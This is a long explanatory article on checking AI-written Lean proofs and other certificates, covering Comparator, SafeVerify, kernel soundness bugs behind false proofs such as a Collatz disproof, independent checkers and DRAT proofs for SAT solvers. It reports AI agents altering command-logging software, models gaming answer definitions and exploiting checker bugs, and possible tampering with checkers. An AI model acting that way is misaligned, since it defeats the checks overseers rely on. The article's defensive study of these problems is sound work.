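Landrun, which is built on Landlock, had a known vulnerability when the page was written. Linux 7.1 is due to include a fix, and the recommended command for starting Comparator guards against the vulnerability until users have that version.

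The second assumption worried Boris Alexeev, who uses AI to work on mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős. In the discussion *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), he explained that he often spends a long time compiling parts of a solution before it is finished. Böving replied that the assumption is there to guard against code that changes files on the machine, including the challenge. The simplest fix is to keep the challenge where the solution's code cannot reach it and run the final check on a fresh machine. Deleting the old compiled files would not be enough if the code had also changed the challenge or Lean itself.

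Rute thought that such attacks were beyond the AI systems of December 2025 and that Comparator was still worth running on a machine that had compiled the solution. That may have been reasonable for Alexeev's work, but the argument is weaker now because, seven months later, OpenAI's agents altered the software that recorded their commands, which was at least as sophisticated as changing a challenge file.

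Some challenges also leave a definition for the solution to fill in. For example, a challenge might be to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem, is true. The solution is supposed to define the answer as "true" or "false" and prove that this answer is equivalent to the hypothesis. A model could instead define the answer as the hypothesis itself. Comparator accepts the resulting proof, which is trivial because every statement is equivalent to itself. Comparator's documentation therefore says that a person or another program must always check such answers.

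Two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, disagree about how much these gaps matter. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, they bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof would pass Comparator within a year and take experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to expose. Max expects this to happen because reinforcement learning tends to produce models that cheat. Thomas also expects more bugs and cheating, but thinks people would find the flaw within 48 hours, partly because they can inspect the exported text without running the solution's code.

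### The malformed number of January 2026

SafeVerify is an earlier tool that also compares a solution with a trusted statement. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* explains that the tool takes two compiled files, rechecks their contents with the proof kernel, compares the statements and checks the axioms. It does not build the solution itself and advises users to do so in a sandbox. PutnamBench, a benchmark of competition problems, has used SafeVerify to check some of its leaderboard entries.

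*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 4 January 2026) presented a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed both SafeVerify and lean4checker. The proof's axiom list contained only one of the standard axioms. The file used an unsafe feature of Lean to create an object in memory that had the type of a whole number but not a valid form.

The proof kernel uses fast built-in routines for whole numbers, and by their results this object was neither greater than a certain limit nor less than or equal to it. Every whole number must be one or the other, so Lean could derive Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction.

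SafeVerify and lean4checker loaded the compiled file, which preserved the malformed object. Comparator instead relied on lean4export, which had to write the object as text and produced the ordinary number 4,294,967,296. When Comparator read the number back, it was well formed and below the limit. This made half of the contradiction false, so Comparator rejected the proof.

SafeVerify's developer, who posts as GasStationManager, released a fix about five and a half hours after Hanson's first message. The tool was already supposed to reject definitions marked unsafe, but it checked for them after the replay, which had left them out. It now checks before the replay, which blocks Hanson's proof. SafeVerify still loads compiled files, however.

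Böving thought the number was a distraction. He expected that a compiled file with pointers to the wrong parts of memory could have the same effect, and argued that the only consistent defence was not to load such files. GasStationManager agreed that Comparator's approach was safer, but thought the proof kernel should handle whole numbers robustly if it had special routines for them. Böving replied that the kernel could not check every pointer it followed, and that everyday Lean is faster because its design assumes well-meaning users.

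Nobody in the discussion demonstrated the pointer attack, so Böving's wider claim remained a prediction. But Hanson's false proof had already shown that replaying a proof in the proof kernel is not enough if the replay starts from corrupted data. Hanson noted that the proof could in principle have claimed rewards on TheoremMarketplace, a site that used SafeVerify. The site's developer said he had kept it on play money because he was not confident it was secure.

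### The verdict and the reader's own machine

Vlad Tsyrklevich, another participant, could see why AI companies would care about false proofs, but he was more worried about his own computer. To understand a Lean proof, people usually step through it in an editor, which runs the proof's code. An attacker could target someone who reviews contributions to Mathlib and then use that person's access to reach many other Lean users.

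Böving's main concern was automated competitions and public claims, where people need a judge that a dishonest author cannot fool. He accepted Tsyrklevich's point about personal computers and noted that Comparator's sandbox already blocks network access. He was less comfortable that it allows reading and writing in `/dev`, and invited suggestions for tighter rules.

Tsyrklevich wanted similar protection built into the editor and on by default, because sandboxing only his own copy of Lean would not protect the people whose code he relied on. Böving thought this might happen eventually, but said it would take much more work than sandboxing a few commands on Linux, because the editor has to run on several operating systems.

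Their priorities suit different users. A company that trains a model on millions of proofs needs a reliable verdict on each one, since nobody will read most of them. A mathematician who reads a few proofs a week would be harmed more by a stolen password than by a false theorem, which colleagues will probably examine anyway.

Opening an AI-written solution in an ordinary editor and later running Comparator on the same machine violates Comparator's second assumption. It is safer to run Comparator first, on a clean machine, and then read the solution in a sandbox. The sandbox is necessary even if the solution passes, because Comparator checks only the finished proof, not what the tactics do when someone opens the file.

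## The false Collatz disproof: when the proof checker is wrong

Every check on Lean's ladder relies on the proof kernel, so an error there can defeat all of them. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture, which is nearly a century old, says that any positive whole number will reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

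Kumar's disproof was wrong, but Lean's proof kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. The file contained no `sorry` and its axiom list was empty. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of a contradiction and reported the error. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to their post-mortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The fix appeared in version 4.32.2.

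In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) independently reproduced the error with a proof that 0 = 1. The proof passed under Lean's strictest checking setting, and running the saved proof through the kernel again did not catch the error.

People would see that 0 = 1 is false, and a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts experts within days, but a false theorem about a piece of software might go unexamined. Brossard points out that the highest level of Common Criteria, a standard that governments use to certify security products, requires a mathematical proof that the product matches its specification. Anyone who had used Lean for such a proof would have to check it again with the repaired version.

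### The argument that escaped checking

Lean treats a theorem as a type and a proof as a value of that type, so checking a proof is a form of type checking. A contradiction corresponds to a type with no values. If the proof kernel accepts an expression of the wrong type, an attacker may be able to turn it into a value of that empty type, which would let them prove anything.

The error concerned definitions of new types. Suppose a file defines a box type that takes two arguments, a label and a type of contents, but stores only the contents. Lean's developers call an argument like the label a phantom parameter, because nothing in the box depends on it. The file then defines a tree as either a leaf or a labelled box of smaller trees.

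1. The definition of a tree refers to itself inside the box. To deal with this, the proof kernel generates a helper type, a special box for trees.
2. Nothing stored in the box mentions the label, so the label does not appear in the helper type.
3. The proof kernel checks the helper type, and the label escapes the check.
4. The accepted definition of a tree can therefore contain a label that breaks Lean's typing rules.

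The fix makes the proof kernel check such arguments too. Ordinary Lean text could not cause the problem, because Lean checks the label earlier, when it translates the text into its core language. But a program inside the file can skip that stage and send a definition straight to the proof kernel. The post-mortem describes the fault as a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

### Why Comparator accepted the proof

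Six days before this fix, version 4.32.1 had repaired a different proof kernel error, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The proof kernel had wrongly accepted certain definitions that contained a variable with no meaning outside its original context. To exploit this, an attacker needed hostile code in the same process as the proof kernel. Lean (2026) notes that such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the error gave attackers no new capability. The error did not affect Comparator, which exports the finished proof as text before checking it.

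Comparator did not protect against the Collatz error, as Lean (2026) acknowledges in the notes for version 4.32.2. The faulty definition was ordinary data, so the export left it unchanged, and Comparator then passed it to a proof kernel that lacked the same check. Moving the grader out of the artifact's reach was the most durable repair in Wang and colleagues' tests of benchmarks, but it can't help when the grader's rules are wrong.

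### Two errors in one proof

Comparator can also run nanoda as a second checker. In March 2026, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, had argued that an attacker would need to find the same error in every independent proof kernel. Kumar's proof passed both official Lean and the older version of nanoda because of a different error in each.

Chris Bailey's nanoda, written in Rust, did check the label. Its own error concerned projections, expressions that take one part out of a larger value, such as the first number in a pair. A projection includes the name of the type it applies to, and nanoda did not verify that name. Jeremy Chen had reported this error, and the fix came a week before Gopinathan's report.

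The two errors were easy to combine because official Lean ignored the label, so an attacker could put any expression there, including one chosen to trigger the error in nanoda. Lean's notes warn that someone could also use the ignored label to exploit unrelated errors in other checkers. De Moura's condition was therefore too strict. An attacker needs only one usable error in each checker and a proof that triggers them all.

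Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that both errors surfaced together because models had become strong enough to find them. If the model had read the report, the danger would be the same as in other software, where attackers can learn from a published fix what still works against people who have not installed it.

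Even so, an up-to-date nanoda should have rejected the disproof on the day Kumar published it, three days before official Lean could. The post-mortem reasonably concludes that independent checking still works, provided that users keep both checkers current. But frequent updates carry their own risk. A reader on Hacker News worried that models would try to tamper with the copies of nanoda that people download, and expected this to be much more common than errors in proof kernels.

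### How independent the checkers are

A third checker, lean4lean, had the same error as official Lean. Its code for type definitions was ported from the official code, so it lacked the same check. Running lean4lean to double-check official Lean's result would not have exposed the false Collatz disproof.

In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, found with the company's internal models. These were further tests of the checkers' independence, and the notes for Lean version 4.33.1 describe how other checkers fared (Lean, 2026).

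| Error in official Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument (Collatz) | Made this check, but an older version had another error | Had the same error |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | Rejected both false proofs | No result reported |
| Data taken out of a proof | Accepted the false proof | Believed unaffected |
| Overflowing memory counter | Unaffected | No result reported |

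The second error came from an attempt to save time. A proof kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, and Lean's method sometimes fails to recognize a pair that is equal. Official Lean grouped expressions it had found equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it would later treat A and C as equal, even where a direct comparison would have failed. The result therefore depended on earlier comparisons. An OpenAI agent used this to make Lean generate a reasoning rule that contradicted its own stated type. Lean now stores each pair separately.

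The third error is the most troubling for de Moura's argument. Lean treats all proofs of one statement as equal, so it must not let a program extract arbitrary data from them. Otherwise, two proofs that some number has a property could yield 2 and 3, and Lean could prove that 2 equals 3. When official Lean could not finish working out whether a value was a proof, it treated the value as something else and dropped this protection. Nanoda accepted the same false proof, even though a different person had written that checker in a different language.

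Programmers can make the same mistake if they work from the same description or study the same code. Lean's developers had copied this faulty check to a second place in their code, and the copy needed a separate repair.

An extra checker adds less protection if it shares errors with another. Suppose three checkers each have a 10% chance of containing an exploitable error, and an attacker can always write one proof that exploits the errors in all of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that a false proof can pass all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If one checker is a port of another and always has the same errors, the chance is 1%, the same as with two independent checkers. Extra checkers protect better against honest mistakes than either figure suggests, because an ordinary faulty proof is not designed to trigger an error in each one.

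### How much a proof kernel should do

Another defence is to make the proof kernel simpler. Lawrence Paulson, who co-created another proof assistant, Isabelle, responds to the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He says he is not gloating, since people have found such errors in Isabelle too and may find another tomorrow.

Paulson asks why systems like Lean build so much into the proof kernel, the part that everyone has to trust. He connects this with proof objects, the complete records of proofs that Lean calls proof terms, and argues that only systems that keep them seem to need everything in the kernel. HOL Light doesn't keep them, and its kernel is about 500 lines long, according to one reader on Hacker News. That kernel has almost no rules for evaluating programs and leaves the work to code that nobody has to trust. Lean's kernel evaluates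 recursive functions itself, so it needs rules for defining them and for making sure that they stop.

Lean's history supports Paulson's view. The paper *Lean4Lean* reports that nobody found such an error in Lean 3's proof kernel throughout its release history. Lean 4 extended the kernel, largely for speed, with arithmetic on very large numbers, nested type definitions like the tree in the box, and built-in projections. These additions brought some errors with them. In the Collatz case, official Lean's error involved nested definitions, and nanoda's involved projections. Lean 3's clean record is less impressive than it sounds, because fewer people, and no AI models of today's strength, were looking for errors in it.

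Readers on Hacker News disagreed about whether Lean could give these features up. Some said that its users want proofs that contain runnable programs, which makes built-in recursion a practical choice. Others thought that Lean could keep a simple core and add features through extensions proved correct. A simpler design that abandoned proof objects altogether might make independent checking harder, because they let nanoda check a proof without running the tactics that built it.

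*Lean4Lean* takes a third approach, proving that the checker itself is correct. Earlier work by the same research effort had shown that Lean's logic is consistent if a somewhat strengthened version of standard set theory is. That result applies to the rules of the logic, but all the errors above were mistakes in implementing those rules. A complete proof of lean4lean's correctness would have ruled out the unchecked argument. Since lean4lean had that error in July 2026, the verification evidently did not yet cover it.

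### What AI searches have found

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for errors in proof assistants. The model produced seven proofs of a contradiction in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in official Lean. These counts are not a safety ranking, because experts did not help equally with every search, and a model may find more errors with good guidance.

The zero for official Lean also did not last long. By 10 August, version 4.33.0 included 12 changes to the proof kernel and related code. Lean (2026) classifies five of them as fixes for soundness errors, which could let a false statement through, and a sixth as possibly one. Two of the five errors, the Collatz error and another in how Lean recognises propositions, affected people who used Comparator without a second checker. The remaining six changes closed no known route to a false proof. Selsam's three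 reports were in addition to these. The unsuccessful search in March was evidently a poor predictor of what a stronger or better-guided model would find by summer.

Brossard quotes de Moura as saying that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are very good at exploiting errors in proof kernels.

The practical danger is small for mathematicians who write their own proofs. Lean (2026) explains that all three of Selsam's routes need deliberately constructed input, so they matter when a proof comes from an untrusted source. But Lean's manual counts unreviewed AI-written proofs as untrusted, and a model could find an exploitable error by chance during training, as DeepSeek's prover may have done.

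Besides fixing individual errors, Lean's developers have added more general checks. The proof kernel now verifies the reasoning rules it generates for each new type, which it previously used without checking. This would catch a rule whose behaviour contradicts its type, whatever mistake had produced it. The kernel also no longer computes whole numbers larger than 128 megabytes, so a short proof can't tie up the machine with an enormous calculation.

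### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean FRO has promised to invest in more independent checkers and more testing. Many people are already writing checkers. In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, listed 36 entries, including some written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. The arena tests each one on 97 invalid proofs that it should reject and 150 valid ones that it should accept. Another 30 unusual cases do not count towards the score because either answer is acceptable.

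The ranking orders checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject. This order is sensible because accepting an invalid proof can make every later theorem worthless, while rejecting a valid one wastes somebody's time. A checker may decline a test that uses features it does not support, and a crash or timeout also counts as declining.

Fifteen entries rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Twelve more accepted none but declined some, and nine accepted between one and six. Official Lean also accepted all 150 valid proofs. Nanoda declined two of them, and lean4lean failed to accept seven.

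Of the nine entries that made a mistake, six accepted the same invalid proof, even though those six were written in five different programming languages. Judging by their names, some of the six probably share code, but not all of them appear to be related. Checking that proof with two of these six checkers would have been no better than checking it with one.

A perfect score on the Arena shows only that a checker resists the errors people have thought to test. One test seems to cover the argument that went unchecked in the Collatz proof. Official Lean now passes that test, which it could not have done on 27 July. The Arena still helps prevent old errors from returning and helps developers of new checkers avoid mistakes made in earlier ones.

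The Arena also shows that running a second checker takes little time. It measures the time needed to check the Mathlib library by counting processor instructions. Official Lean takes about 34 minutes, nanoda 16 and lean4lean 40, so running all three on the entire library takes about an hour and a half. The fastest entry takes 63 seconds. Users can keep exported proofs and check them again whenever a checker improves.

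### Errors beneath and beside the proof kernel

A proof kernel depends on other software to run. The last error in the table was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for every Lean program. The runtime counts how many places use each object so that it can free the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had only 32 bits, so an attacker could overflow it by creating enough uses of one object, and Lean could then free memory that was still in use. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove a contradiction. The counter now stops at its limit.

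Nanoda was unaffected because it does not use Lean's runtime. Lean4lean is written in Lean, so it may well have been exposed. Official Lean also relies on GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, and its portable Linux releases had used an old version whose errors could make Lean accept false results in rare cases. A checker that does its arithmetic differently would catch these false results. Two checkers should therefore differ in their runtime and libraries as well as in their own code.

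Gopinathan had found another runtime error in April 2026, which he describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me). Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then told the agent to look for faults. It tested the program on about 106 million inputs over roughly 19 hours.

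The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. But a small archive with an enormous listed file size could make Lean's runtime miscalculate how much memory to reserve, then write past the end of it. This error affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. The agent also crashed lean-zip through the code that reads archive headers, which had no theorems about it. Gopinathan finds the absence of errors in the verified code more remarkable than the bugs, and it is strong evidence that the proofs were worth having.

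The string-slicing error behind the few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem was in compiled code, not in the proof kernel. Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method. Unlike the Collatz disproof, this false proof had a warning in its axiom list.

Checking the proofs with more kernels would not have prevented the runtime error that Gopinathan found, because anyone who opens an archive with lean-zip still runs compiled code on Lean's runtime.

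## Certificates for SAT solvers: checking an answer without running it

Opening an archive with lean-zip means running lean-zip. But when AI output is an answer instead of a program, a tester can sometimes check it without running the code that produced it. The best-developed example comes from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Hardware designers use them to look for errors in chips, and mathematicians use them to search for patterns or prove that none exist.

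If there are values that satisfy the formula, the solver returns them. If there are none, it writes a proof of that, and a small separate program checks the proof. The certificate is either the values or the proof. The checker reads it as data, so the solver can run on somebody else's machine and nobody has to trust its code.

### Checking a satisfying assignment

Choosing compatible packages for a project is a small problem of this kind. Let a mean "install package A", b mean "install package B" and c mean "use the new version of Python rather than the old one".

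| Number | Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a or b | The project needs at least one of the two packages |
| 2 | not a, or c | A works only with the new Python |
| 3 | not b, or not c | B works only with the old Python |
| 4 | not a, or b | A needs B |

A clause is true if at least one of its parts is true, and the formula is true if every clause is. Suppose the solver returns a = false, b = true and c = false. Clause 1 is true because b is true, clauses 2 and 4 are true because a is false, and clause 3 is true because c is false. Every clause is true, so the answer is correct regardless of how the solver found it.

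Another part of the project needs either A or a feature of the new Python, which adds a fifth clause, "a or c". The solver now reports that no solution exists. With three variables, a tester could check this by trying all eight combinations, but 300 variables have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe, so for a problem that size the tester needs a proof.

### Refuting the formula line by line

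Solvers commonly write these proofs in DRAT, a format described in *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016). Each line adds or deletes a clause. To test a new clause, the checker sets all its parts to false and looks for an existing clause with only one part that could still be true. That part must then be true, which may leave other clauses with only one possible true part. The checker repeats this step, called unit propagation. If some clause ends up with no part that could be true, the new clause's parts cannot all be false, so the new clause follows from the existing ones.

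The five clauses have a three-line refutation:

| Line | Rule | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Add "not a" | The clause must follow by unit propagation | Suppose a is true. Clause 2 requires c and clause 4 requires b, but clause 3 forbids having both. |
| Delete clause 2 | No check needed | Removing a requirement cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. |
| Add the empty clause | Unit propagation must reach a contradiction without any supposition | Since a is false, clause 1 requires b and clause 5 requires c. Clause 3 again forbids having both. |

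The empty clause has no part that could be true, so if the checker accepts it, the formula has no solution. With the variables numbered 1 to 3, the whole proof file consists of the lines `-1 0`, `d -1 3 0` and `0`, where a minus sign means "not", `d` means "delete" and 0 ends each line.

The solver could not have written only the last line, because none of the original clauses has a single part and unit propagation would have had nowhere to start. The proof also fails when applied to the first four clauses alone, which do have a solution. The line "not a" passes, but then clause 1 requires b, clause 3 requires the old Python, and no contradiction appears.

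DRAT also allows some clauses that do not follow from the formula. Suppose the project had only clauses 1, 2 and 4. The clause "c" does not follow from them, since B with the old Python is a solution, but the solver could still add it because any solution still works after switching to the new Python. Under the general rule, called RAT, the checker finds every existing clause that contains the opposite of the new clause's first part. It combines the rest of each such clause with the new one and tests the result by unit propagation. Here no clause contains "not c", so "c" passes without a test.

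Heule's checker, DRAT-trim, departs from the format by ignoring instructions to delete clauses with only one literal. This makes it simpler and faster, but it can reject a proof that is valid under the format or accept one that is not. An accepted proof still establishes the result, because the proof is valid without those deletions.

### Verifying the checker

*Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML* (Tan, Heule and Myreen, 2023) discusses why someone who does not trust a solver should trust a proof checker. One reason is that a checker is much simpler, so people can audit its code. Another is that researchers have proved some checkers' methods correct. But such a proof usually leaves gaps, because unverified tools translate the method into a program, unverified code reads the files, and an unverified compiler produces the machine code.

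Their checker, cake_lpr, closes these gaps. They wrote it in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and proved that if the resulting machine code prints its success message, the input file contains a formula with no solution. Users still have to trust the models of the processor and file system, as well as HOL4, the proof assistant the team used. HOL4's proof kernel could contain an error, as Lean's did.

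Searching for the clauses needed at each step would make a verified checker slower and harder to prove correct, so an unverified tool does the search first and adds the clauses it finds to the proof as hints. For "not a", the hint would be clauses 2, 4 and 3, in that order. If the hints are wrong, cake_lpr rejects the proof, so a bug in the search tool can waste time but not cause a false pass.

CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists related checkers for other problems, including optimisation. For example, if a solver claims to have found the cheapest delivery schedule, the schedule shows that its cost is achievable, and a proof can show that no cheaper schedule exists.

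### What the SAT competitions require

The annual SAT competitions have required proofs in their tracks for unsatisfiable formulas since 2013, according to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT*. In 2014, a few runs produced proofs that exceeded the local storage limit of 100 GB.

In the 2026 SAT Competition, solvers in every track had to return the variable values when they found a solution, and those in the Main track also had to write proofs of unsatisfiability. The competition's *Output Format* page lists the organisers' verified checkers. A wrong answer or a wrong certificate disqualifies a solver, according to *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*. A solver therefore cannot win by just printing "unsatisfiable", whereas a SWE-bench patch could pass by printing fake test results. The organisers still have to run the solvers, because the competition also compares their speed.

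Proofs are harder to handle when many solvers work on one formula and exchange clauses. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) announces the first formally verified checker that works in real time with such a group. The checker added less than 20% to the running time compared with an unverified real-time checker. This figure does not measure the overhead compared with solving without any check.

### A proof of almost 200 terabytes

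The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple because 3² + 4² = 5². The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that such a split exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

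A computer can check a suitable split of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. Every such split puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group, and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so it cannot go in either group. Proving that every suitable split has this arrangement is the hard part.

The team divided the problem into a million cases. Solving them took about 35,000 processor hours, and checking the proofs took another 16,000. The proofs filled almost 200 terabytes, or 14 after compression. That was still too much to share, so the team published a 68-gigabyte file that describes how they divided the problem. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proofs in about 13,000 processor hours and then check them.

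This gives up one advantage of certificates, because the person checking now has to run a solver. They still do not have to trust its answers, but they should run it in a sandbox if they did not write it.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of the proof, using a formally verified program. Reproducing the proof took 508 processor days, and converting it to a more detailed format, which filled 389 terabytes, took 871 more. The verified check used at most 67 megabytes of memory but took 2,608 processor days, about five times as long as finding the proof. Checking is therefore not always easier than solving, even when the rule for each line is simple.

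Neither proof shows that the formula correctly describes Pythagorean triples. Heule, Kullmann and Marek generated the formula with 19 lines of C, short enough for a person to check. If an AI system supplies both the formula and the proof, somebody should rewrite the formula from the original question, just as Comparator uses a trusted theorem statement for Lean.

### Programs that justify each answer

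Ordinary programs can return certificates too. In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues define a certifying algorithm as one that returns each output with evidence that a bug has not corrupted it. They knew of more than 100 such algorithms.

One example is a program that decides whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every link joins different colours. If they can, the program returns the colouring, and if not, it returns a loop with an odd number of links. Such a loop proves that no colouring exists, because the colours would have to alternate around it and the starting point would need to be both red and green. The user can check the loop without knowing why every network that cannot be coloured this way contains one.

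A sorting function could return each number's original position along with the sorted list. For the input 3, 1, 2, it would return 1, 2, 3 and the positions 2, 3, 1. The checker confirms that the output is in order, that it uses every position exactly once, and that each number matches the input at its stated position. GenProg's empty list would fail the second check because it uses none of the positions.

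Checking a certificate with each answer catches wrong answers while the function is in use. If the function fails only on lists of more than a million numbers, which a test suite could easily miss, the user finds out the first time it fails. But the user still has to run the function, and has no correct answer when the check fails. A tester who wants this protection could ask an AI system for a certifying program and write the checker separately. McConnell and colleagues note that many problems have no known suitable certificate.

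### Proof-carrying code

A certificate can also describe how a program will behave, so that the recipient can check the certificate before running the program. George Necula called this proof-carrying code in his 1997 paper of the same name.

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read and change.
2. The author compiles the program and proves that it obeys the policy.
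3. The recipient calculates, from the compiled program itself, a logical statement that implies the program is safe.
4. The recipient checks that the supplied proof proves this statement, then runs the program without further safety checks.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) gives an example in which an operating system's policy lets a program read a tag and the data next to it, but change the data only if the tag is not zero. Suppose a program reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise writes the data. The statement to prove is that the tag is readable and that the data is writable whenever the tag is not zero. The policy guarantees both, so the proof is easy. Without the test for zero, the statement would require the data to be writable in every case. The policy does not guarantee that, so no valid proof would exist.

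Tampering with the program or the proof usually makes the check fail. If the altered program still passes, it is safe under the policy. The recipient must trust the policy and the proof checker, but not the author or the author's compiler.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside the operating-system kernel. Each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check and needed checking only once, and the filters then ran faster than those made safe by other methods. The proofs covered only safety, so a filter that discarded every packet could pass. These filters had no loops, and Necula and Lee could generate their proofs automatically, but they expected proof generation to be a serious obstacle for programs in general.

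### Asking AI systems for the proof

Proofs about software take a lot of work. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) cites an earlier project that needed 8.9 lines of proof for each line of code to verify a Haskell library. The 2025 study found that language models did significantly better on small proofs than on large ones.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reports a larger success with a newer model. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, proved in Rocq that one stage of a compiler preserves a program's meaning. The researchers gave high-level guidance, occasionally explained the reasoning in words, and reviewed the result, but wrote none of the Rocq proofs. The model had an earlier proof of a similar stage to follow, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how it would perform on unfamiliar problems.

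*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) cites several benchmarks that require models to produce both code and proofs, including VERINA, CLEVER, VeriContest and AlgoVeri. The paper tests whether the proofs still hold after someone restructures the program. This matters because a proof that breaks after every edit has to be repaired before anyone can rely on the new version.

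Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, built lean-zip and its proofs with Claude Code in about two months and 660 sessions, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026).

Proofs in Lean and Rocq are less convenient certificates than DRAT files, because their tactics still have to run in a sandbox first.

### What a certificate cannot settle

A certificate is still untrusted input. A DRAT file is only a list of numbers, but if the parser is faulty, a malformed file could crash the checker or take control of it. The proof of cake_lpr covers its parser, which removes much of this risk, but the program can still run out of memory. A tester should therefore limit the checker's memory, storage and time. If the checker reaches a limit, the tester has no verdict and should not treat the result as a pass.

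A proof also establishes only the property somebody stated. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy lean-zip's theorem about recovering the original, but it would save no space. kirancodes.me compares the crash in lean-zip's unverified archive reader with earlier test results for CompCert, a verified C compiler. Testers found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

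For many software tasks, nobody has stated the required property precisely. A GitHub user may report only that a page looks wrong, and Bun's users expect a new version to behave like the previous one in many small ways. Someone would have to state those expectations formally before a proof could help, and could easily miss some.

Speed usually has to be measured. Necula and Lee left the cache and timing out of their processor model because a complete model would have been very complex and hard to trust. A proof that a GPU kernel computes the right numbers would remove the need to test its arithmetic, but the kernel would still have to be timed on a real chip.
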